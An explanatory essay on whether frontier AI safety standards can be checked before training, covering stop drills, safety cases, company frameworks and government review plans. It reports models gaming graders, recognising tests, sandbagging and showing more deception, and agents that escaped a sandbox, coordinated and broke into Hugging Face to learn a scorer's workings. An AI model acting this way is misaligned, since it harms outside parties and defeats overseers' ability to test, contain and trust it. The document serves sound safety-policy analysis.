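# Can frontier AI safety standards be verified before a training run begins?

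## What a testable standard must contain, and what can be inspected before training

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude or the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A safety standard for developing them is a set of requirements meant to prevent severe harm, for example a model helping with biological weapons or itself breaking into another company's computers. In 2026 developers began to say that some evidence of safety should come before training. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require companies to assess safety and security risks before training a new frontier model, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

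A before-training check has to yield its result before a given training run starts, when the model whose safety is in question does not exist yet. The model's abilities emerge in training rather than being written in one by one, and the developer measures them afterwards. The check can therefore examine only other things, such as the plan for the run, the computers that will carry it out, or an earlier model.

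### How a frontier model comes into being

A training run is one planned use of computing power to create or change a model. The first and broadest phase is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Pretraining is part of training, and the "pre" means that it comes before the later phases. It is also the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). As training proceeds, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can test each one.

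Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. In an RL run, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, often using tools. A grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Employees then use the model for their own work, which counts as internal deployment, and public release comes last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

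A developer can also return to training after testing a model. In 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people intend. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to use the same base model for additional RL runs. Each of those runs would start from an existing model, which could be tested before the run began.

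"Before training" occurs more than once in a model's development, and the available evidence differs each time. An examiner can test the model that an RL run will change before that run begins. Before pretraining, the new model is only a set of random numbers, so the examiner has to rely on the previous generation and on small trial models built with similar methods.

Developers made decisions of both kinds in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations. In November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest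 AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic made this decision before the run began, but as reported, only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied, and a standard needs criteria that others can apply.

### Standards, company frameworks and laws

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write technical standards for industry, define a standard in their 2021 drafting rules as a document that gives rules for common and repeated use, has been agreed by consensus, and has been approved by a recognised body. They define a requirement as a provision with "objectively verifiable" criteria that anyone claiming to conform must meet without deviation. A standard becomes binding only when a law or contract refers to it.

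Frontier developers have mostly published safety frameworks, which are policies that each company writes for its own models and can rewrite. According to *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, a framework names the risks, sets capability thresholds (levels of ability that require stronger safeguards), and describes the tests, the safeguards and the process for updating the policy. The brief allows for assessments before and during training, perhaps at every doubling or quadrupling of some relevant ability. Early practice was narrower. The evaluation nonprofit METR compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that evaluations typically took place during training, before deployment and after deployment.

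Frameworks also use language that ISO/IEC would not accept. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches the "High" capability level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The ISO/IEC rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. OpenAI also announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but a standard could contain only those requirements, and only in a form that an outsider could verify.

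A law binds companies without their agreement, but it can let them decide much of the detail. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so as worded they begin once a model already exists.

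OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported from unnamed sources that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Such a body would have to write criteria that people outside the three companies can apply.

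### The parts of a working standard

A standard that others can apply must specify its scope, the hazard it addresses, the quantity to measure, the test method, the pass mark, the tolerated error, who checks, what happens after a failure, and how the standard is revised.

A standard's scope is the set of runs it covers, and it is easy to leave partly undefined. Since the summer, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is one of its earlier models). An outside examiner could determine whether a run involves tools, but would need to know which tests count to determine whether a checkpoint has reached Sol's capability. The examiner would also need a rule for checkpoints that beat Sol on some tests and lose on others.

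The hazard is the harm the requirement should prevent. Some hazards arise during the training run. For example, a model with tools may get out of its test environment, or a thief may copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Others arise only once people use the finished product, and a single requirement rarely covers both kinds.

A testable standard must also specify the quantity, the method of measuring it and the pass mark. An exact number is no help without a method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which a system is unacceptable if it has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. At that rate, an observer would have to wait ten million years on average to see one such event, so any verdict would have to come from an argument about the system rather than a count.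 Buhl and colleagues offer the figure as part of a sketch and do not claim that the sketch would suffice. The ISO/IEC rules exclude a claim about stability, reliability or lifetime from a standard if no known test can verify it in a reasonably short time, and they do not accept a manufacturer's guarantee as a substitute.

Drafters most easily forget to specify the tolerated error. Every test passes some things it should fail, and the standard has to state how often that may happen. AI models add another source of error, because a model may perform better after the test, with cleverer prompting or more training. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. The assessment lapses once the model improves beyond that buffer.

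The remaining parts of a testable standard concern people and procedure. ISO/IEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025), a guide to writing documents used to check compliance, covers rules for the organisations that do the checking as well as requirements and test methods. The standard must also set the consequence of a failure in advance, for instance that the run does not start. Because the field is so young, the text must be open to revision. ISO/IEC publish Technical Specifications for subjects "still under technical development". These may contain requirements but do not yet have the standing of an International Standard.

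### Turning "the run must be safe" into a criterion

Suppose a drafting committee starts with "The run must be safe." Two honest examiners could disagree about the same run because one is thinking of theft of the weights and the other of a model that breaks into outside systems. The committee therefore picks one hazard, a model that does damage while it trains, and one protection against it. The second draft reads, "The developer must be able to stop the run promptly and reliably." This is better, but most of its wording is still too vague to test.

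| Words in the drafts | Why two examiners could disagree | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "the run" | A small experiment and the largest run of the year both qualify | Any RL run in which the model can execute code |
| "safe" | The word covers many unrelated hazards | All model output ceases after a stop order |
| "be able to" | The developer may claim an ability that nobody has seen | The developer has done it, in drills on the same machines |
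| "promptly" | One examiner thinks of seconds, the other of an hour | Within 60 seconds |
| "reliably" | Nobody has fixed a number of trials or of permitted failures | 59 drills, no failures |

The finished criterion might then run as follows. Its numbers are illustrative.

> Before any RL run in which the model can execute code, the developer shall carry out 59 stop drills on the cluster reserved for that run, while the starting checkpoint works on tasks like those planned. An outside examiner shall choose the times and give no notice. In every drill, all model output shall stop within 60 seconds of the stop order. The examiner shall time this with a clock accurate to one second and count any doubtful reading as late. If any stop is late, the run shall not begin until the developer has corrected the cause and passed a new series of 59 drills. Any change to the stop mechanism voids the result.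 The standards body shall review the 60-second limit once a year and after any incident in which a stop came too late.

An examiner needs 59 clean drills in a row to rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. If the stop mechanism failed 5 per cent of the time, the chance of such a series would be 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent or more with the same confidence would take 299 clean drills. Both figures assume that the drills are independent and that conditions in the real run resemble those in the drills.

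The limit itself seems attainable. OpenAI says its "Control Room" system can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own off switch.

Two examiners with the same readings would now reach the same verdict, but they would be judging something much narrower than safety. Someone must first give the stop order, and that takes longer than carrying it out. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaced suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. On those figures, the stop order could come an hour after the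 first sign of trouble, and the last 35 seconds would make up about one per cent of the delay. A committee that measured only the final step, because it is the easiest to time, would leave out most of the delay. It would also need criteria for the alert, the decision, and how much suspicious activity the monitors miss altogether.

### Inspecting a process and predicting a model

An examiner can run the stop drill before training because the cluster, the off switch and the starting checkpoint already exist. A standard such as "The trained model shall not deceive its users" can't be tested at that stage, even if a committee defines deception, chooses a test and sets a pass mark, because there is no trained model yet.

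Ordinary standards avoid this situation by testing the product. Under the ISO/IEC rules, drafters should usually specify tests on the final product rather than requirements on the manufacturing process. The rules allow exceptions where someone has to inspect the process itself, such as for pressure vessels. A standard applied before training has to rely almost entirely on that exception.

Before training begins, an examiner can inspect the data, the training method, the planned amount of computation (counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP), and the tasks and graders of a reinforcement learning (RL) run. These describe what the developer intends to do, so someone has to confirm later that the run followed the plan.

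Security can be inspected too, though the available numbers can mislead. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable. That figure reflects a lot of work but doesn't indicate how many issues remain. A criterion would need a better measure of the remaining weaknesses, such as the share of staged attacks that succeed.

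Isolation can be tested directly. OpenAI says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of barriers, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. An examiner who had read only the network plan would presumably have approved that cluster, so testing the isolation matters more than reviewing the plan.

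The examiner can test monitoring the same way, by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. The examiner can also check how much the monitors cover and how much computing power they use. In OpenAI's system, automatic detectors look at the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass doubtful cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company says the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Written stopping rules are even easier to check, because the examiner only has to confirm that they exist, name the person who can halt the run, and state what triggers a halt.

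The examiner can also test the previous model and the small trial models as thoroughly as time permits, but the results describe only those models. Applying them to the new model requires prediction. Developers have tools for this, including scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. The new model's capabilities and dispositions, such as whether it stays within its instructions when a shortcut is available, can still only be forecast.

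Dispositions can get worse from one version to the next. According to an account quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking for permission. Good results for the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one. Even tests on the model itself can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks brought out new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

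Some safeguards that look purely physical also require prediction. An examiner can establish that a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) withstood every attack by today's strongest model, but whether it will withstand the model that emerges halfway through the run depends on how capable that model turns out to be. A standard can make this dependence explicit by approving the sandbox only while checkpoints stay below a stated score on a stated test. The developer would have to renew the approval beyond that point, much as the buffer works in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. An examiner can then check the forecast during the run, although the initial approval covers less.

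### Safety cases

A developer could meet every individual criterion of this kind and still train something dangerous because the list omitted a hazard. Other industries use a document called a safety case to address a system's safety as a whole. Buhl and colleagues define it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, similarly describe "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

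The core of a safety case is a claim, an argument and the evidence, all within a stated scope. For an RL run, the claim might be that the model will not cause damage outside the cluster while it trains. The argument might be that the barriers will contain the model, and that if one fails, staff will notice and stop the run before harm results. The evidence would include the break-out attempts, the planted misbehaviour and the stop drills. The weakness is that this evidence comes from the starting checkpoint, while the claim covers every later state of the model, so the developer has to argue that the evidence still applies as the model changes. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. They do not accept "we followed the best available practice" as a claim, because a safety case has to be about the outcome.

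The drawback of this breadth is that a reviewer must judge whether a safety case is convincing, and two competent reviewers may disagree about that in a way they would not about a measurement. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Their main example is the decision to deploy a model, and they mention the decision to begin a training run only as a further possible use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's more recent guidelines for RL runs describe full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards.

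## The view that only a trained model can be tested

Many people in the field would rather assess a model after training, when an examiner can give it a task and see whether it succeeds. If a safety case is written before training, reviewers have to judge an argument about a model that nobody has tried yet. On this view, a standard should place few requirements on the training run and focus on the weeks between the end of training and release.

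Supporters of this view usually make two claims. The first is that abilities are facts about a trained model, so any judgement made before the model is trained is a guess. The second is that the time to intervene is at release, because that is when outsiders get access to the model. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) provides some of the best support for the claim about evidence. He writes that if a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, the least important items may take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95 per cent is presumably a figure of speech. But he says that Anthropic saw this pattern several times under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and a company can rewrite its policy far more easily than a legislature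 can rewrite a law.

Mistakes are also easier to correct once a model exists. Further tests can reveal that an examiner wrongly failed a finished model, but if an official forbids a run that would have been harmless, nobody finds out. But by the end of training, the developer has paid for the run and wants to sell the result, so a refusal at that stage meets the most resistance.

### A capability evaluation, step by step

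A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including things its developer doesn't want people to use it for. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how the method works in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the main figures.

The evaluators start with a threat model, a description of how harm would occur. Anthropic's lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, concerns a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5.1, the limiting factor for novel weapons is rare expert talent, so a model crosses CB-2 if it can functionally replace such experts.

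Evaluators can't ask volunteers to design a weapon, so they need test tasks that call for similar skills. For Mythos 5.2, participants used the model on a problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders scored their reports and estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of the 16 on the rare earths problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

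Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything the model can do. A weak effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a test of covert influence campaigns in which the company used a variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide ability. Elicitation was imperfect in the Mythos 5.2 exercise, where teams reported significant operational problems, some caused by the surrounding software and tools. The scores may therefore understate what the model could do in a better setup.

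The evaluators then compare the results with the threshold, and here the results were mixed. The estimated labour saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic had already treated similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 as ruling out CB-2.

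In the last step, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. thezvi agreed, but complained that the company had not stated what higher number would have changed the answer. The exercise had a quantity to measure and a method for measuring it but no pass mark, so two examiners with the same 15 days and the same result of 3 out of 10 could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

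A numerical threshold helps but does not settle every case. Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Shortly before the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes the threshold, and thezvi argues that Anthropic could not then confidently claim to be below it. The estimate was also for a different internal model from the one Anthropic was releasing, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

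### Company frameworks

Most company safety frameworks follow the same sequence, and the test result determines which safeguards apply. According to METR, twelve developers had published such frameworks by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds and seven addressed elicitation. All twelve described protections for deployment, and eleven covered the security of model weights.

Few of the thresholds are numerical. Microsoft argues that qualitative levels give flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing, whereas xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. OpenAI's definition of its "High" level in biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. The "Critical" level requires much more, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

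Under its framework, OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of models that reach the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them. Google DeepMind moved in the same direction in 2025 by requiring a safety case before large internal rollouts, as well as before external deployment, once a model reaches certain thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Eight of the twelve policies that METR compared included conditions for halting development, though Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause.

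These provisions weaken the claim about timing, since the companies themselves accept that release can be too late, but they don't weaken the claim about evidence. A developer learns that a model has reached Critical by testing a version that already exists. How much danger builds up between tests depends on how often the developer tests and how fast the model improves.

The European Union's code of practice partly addresses this problem by asking developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers must therefore describe the next tier before the model reaches it, even though they can only confirm it afterwards.

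### Three plans for review before release

Three plans for moving the review outside the company appeared in June and July 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and Amodei's essay followed later that month. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He has since given up running Google's AI work but remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

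| | What brings a model under review | Who tests it | When | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified measure of cyber ability | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The order authorises no licensing or preclearance |
| Amodei, June | Training compute above a threshold | A government agency or private evaluators it authorises | Before release, with power to act afterwards too | Government may block or reverse the release |
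| Hassabis, July | Scores on benchmarks that a new body chooses | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Up to 30 days before release | None at first; later, no deployment in the US market |

Hassabis wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, developers would have to pass them to deploy models in the United States. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and check for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps quarterly at first, and eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. Hassabis also mentions a coordinated slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.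 That would affect much more than the release of models, but he does not say what finding would trigger it.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year. Under his triggering test, a developer planning a run can't learn whether its model counts as "Frontier-class" until it has a model to score.

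Amodei's trigger is easier to apply early, since a developer knows roughly how much computing power it intends to use, but his checks still come later. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that would require testing for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would also require security measures and prompt reports of serious incidents. He expects the strongest systems eventually to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and to need stricter rules, but in June he thought it was too soon to write them. By 30 November he was proposing a law that would require an assessment before training.

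Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower than either plan. It concerns cyber ability and leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to designate a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask about models still under development, so they can start talks before training ends. The 30 days end at the first release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and that release may come well before the public gets access.

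The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, under a voluntary scheme, a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. If a model under review turns out to be dangerous, the order itself gives officials no new power to stop its release.

### A review nobody outside can assess

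The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the records on 1 September. On 30 October the government identified 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them in full. They included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked for the framework's release.

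Some secrecy has a plausible purpose. Anyone who knows which cyber tasks the NSA uses can train a model to do badly on them, and the test results could point attackers to useful techniques. A Semafor columnist offered another explanation, that officials have no settled safety test to hide. He compared the situation to aviation in the 1920s, before decades of regulation and research made flying safe, and suggested that the framework's real use was to give the government advance notice of what was coming.

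Undisclosed criteria are still a serious defect in a standard, whatever the reason for them. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable and asks only that its rules be knowable. She would publish the categories of ability that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength, for example. In her view, a developer should be able to predict before a run ends whether the resulting model will be subject to review. A secret threshold makes that impossible, even for a developer who wants to comply.

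Outside scrutiny was shrinking at the same time. The small US government centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute until the US government had tested them, enikos.gr reported, citing Politico. Outsiders therefore have few independent results to compare with the classified ones.

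### The case against gates on development

Some critics think that testing the model, at any stage, is the wrong way to look for safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts that are not available to the model. A phishing email may read like an ordinary business message and be harmful only because of the page it links to. Making a model refuse to write all such emails would block much legitimate work, and the recipient's spam filter is more likely to catch the fraud. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour strengthening society's defences over limiting who may build powerful models, partly because they think such limits concentrate power.

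Anthropic's products illustrate the first part of their argument. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with identical weights, but their risks differ. Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos has looser ones, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce likewise told NPR that risk also depends on what a model is used for and who gets access.

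If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a clean test result cannot show that a model is safe either. Like a safety case, it can support a claim about one model in one setting. Their argument is weaker when the model itself does the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation with no malicious customer and no product in use. The argument is also weaker for a stolen model, because the thief chooses the setting.

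Other opponents distrust the government as gatekeeper. In June the US commerce secretary put Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, TechCentral reported. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and said that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch both models off worldwide, for nineteen days by De Mooy's count. Anthropic complained that the negotiations to restore them had no rules, protocol or playbook.

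With that experience in mind, Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, warns that the executive can now choose which companies may release products and which customers may have them. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, the plaintiff in the records case, so he is not a neutral source, and the order itself does not grant this power. But the June shutdown shows that the government had other ways to exert pressure. Requiring approval before training could make the problem worse, because an official could always justify refusing a run by what the model might have become, without having to account for test results as a reviewer of a finished model does.

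The commercial version of the objection is that safety rules protect companies that can already afford to meet them. When Amodei published his proposal, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that a process involving only the companies would solve the companies' problems while giving governments cover.

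Supporters of review have answers to both complaints, but their answer to the first is better. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which release would go ahead unless the government cited a specific legal power. Every refusal would come with written reasons and a right of appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director should not both set the standard and decide who meets it, and suggests that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the evaluation standards. Both remedies would work for a review before training if someone could write the criteria in advance.

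Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, which partly addresses the concern that review protects incumbents. But the exemption spares small developers the cost of review only until they begin to compete with the largest ones, when that cost would matter most to competition. A fee scaled to revenue, or free testing for newcomers, might help, but neither would remove the advantage of a company that has already been through the process several times.

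### Tests that models recognise, exploit or outgrow

The claim about evidence holds only if the test shows what the model will do outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results carry over to other settings. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Needham and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, a mixture of both, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored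 0.92.

That experiment asked the models directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reports that the model raised the subject unprompted in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This increase is more worrying than the 13 per cent figure because it suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the model's belief that it was being tested.

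In early 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found so much explicit awareness of testing that it gave no formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to get much evidence. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. Counts of how often a model writes that it is being tested are lower bounds, since it may recognise a test without writing so.

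A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some tests more than others. In a test of honesty, a model that recognises the setup may behave better than usual. In a test of ability, it would have to underperform on purpose (sandbagging). A developer can partly guard against this by training the model to do its best on the task. A high score for a dangerous skill is therefore more reliable than a low one, and a failed honesty test is more reliable than a pass.

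A model can also corrupt a test result by exploiting the scoring. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score without doing the assigned task. Rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. These figures do not measure awareness, since a model can find a loophole without knowing it is being tested. But because the rates differ so much, the same raw score can mean different things for two models.

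A threshold tied to a benchmark also stops working once most models score near the maximum, because the benchmark no longer separates a capable model from a dangerously capable one. Models have not reached that point on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US testing centre. The best models answer about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

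Hassabis's plan to replace tests regularly deals with saturation but makes scores harder to compare over time. If last year's limit was 70 per cent on one test, the standards body must decide which score on the new test is equivalent. New questions may also still have the wrong form. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that tests using a single prompt can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model may refuse a request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times.

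An examiner who distrusts tests of the finished model because of these flaws has even less reason to trust a forecast extrapolated from its predecessor. The flaws do mean that a pass after training needs an error margin and that monitoring has to continue once the model is in use.

### Harm before release

The claim about timing is weaker. It holds for harms that can happen only once outsiders can use the model, such as a stranger getting help with a weapon. But a model that acts through tools can do damage as soon as its developer gives it those tools. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, which is when an after-training standard would check for safety. Such a model therefore needs to be tested under approved conditions.

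Anthropic similarly argues in its August report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from external use, at least where the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. The company now reviews models before internal deployment. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

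A company's internal models can also be more capable than its public ones. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration was for a model that Anthropic was using but had not released. If automated research is the hazard, a review 30 days before release may come months after a model has begun speeding up work on its successor.

A model can also be stolen before release, since every checkpoint is a file that someone can copy. The most valuable checkpoints exist before the release review begins. A thief who took the weights of Fable would have those of Mythos as well, and could run them without Anthropic's external filters or account checks. Government review may add to the risk, because sensitive model details held in federal systems could become a target, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

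Supporters of after-training checks can respond by testing sooner and more often, at each checkpoint and before each internal rollout. This is an improvement, and it is consistent with their view that only a trained model can be tested. But a checkpoint must exist before it can be tested, so the safeguards that contain the model and prevent its theft have to be working before anyone knows whether that checkpoint needs them.

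## The view that the conditions of training can be approved in advance

If the safeguards have to work before anyone knows what a checkpoint can do, an examiner can start by reviewing them. The developer would need approval for the place where the model trains, the monitoring of what it does there, and the rules for stopping the run, but not for the model itself.

The strongest version of this view does not require predicting the model's final abilities. Suppose examiners have established that a cluster can contain any model scoring up to 70 on some test of hacking skill. They can approve a run on that cluster for as long as the model's checkpoints score no higher than 70. If the model improves faster than the developer expected, the run stops sooner, which loses the developer time and money but doesn't put outsiders at risk.

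The run has to stop somewhat before 70, because the developer tests only at intervals and a test can understate what a model can do. Let C be the top of the range in which the safeguards work, s the latest score, g the most the model could gain before the next test, and e the most by which a test could understate its ability. The run may continue only while

s + g + e ≤ C

If, for illustration, C is 70, g is 6 and e is 4, the developer must pause once a checkpoint scores above 60. Before the run, the examiner needs evidence for these three values, but no estimate of how good the finished model will be.

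Approving the conditions of training in advance addresses only the harm those conditions can prevent. A secure cluster, for example, does not stop a customer from using the finished model to plan an attack a year later, so most supporters would also keep some review before release.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model using agents, which are copies of the model that work on their own with tools. The agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The apparent purpose was to find out how the test's scorer worked.

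A review scheduled for release would have examined this model only after the damage, which an earlier alarm might have prevented. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

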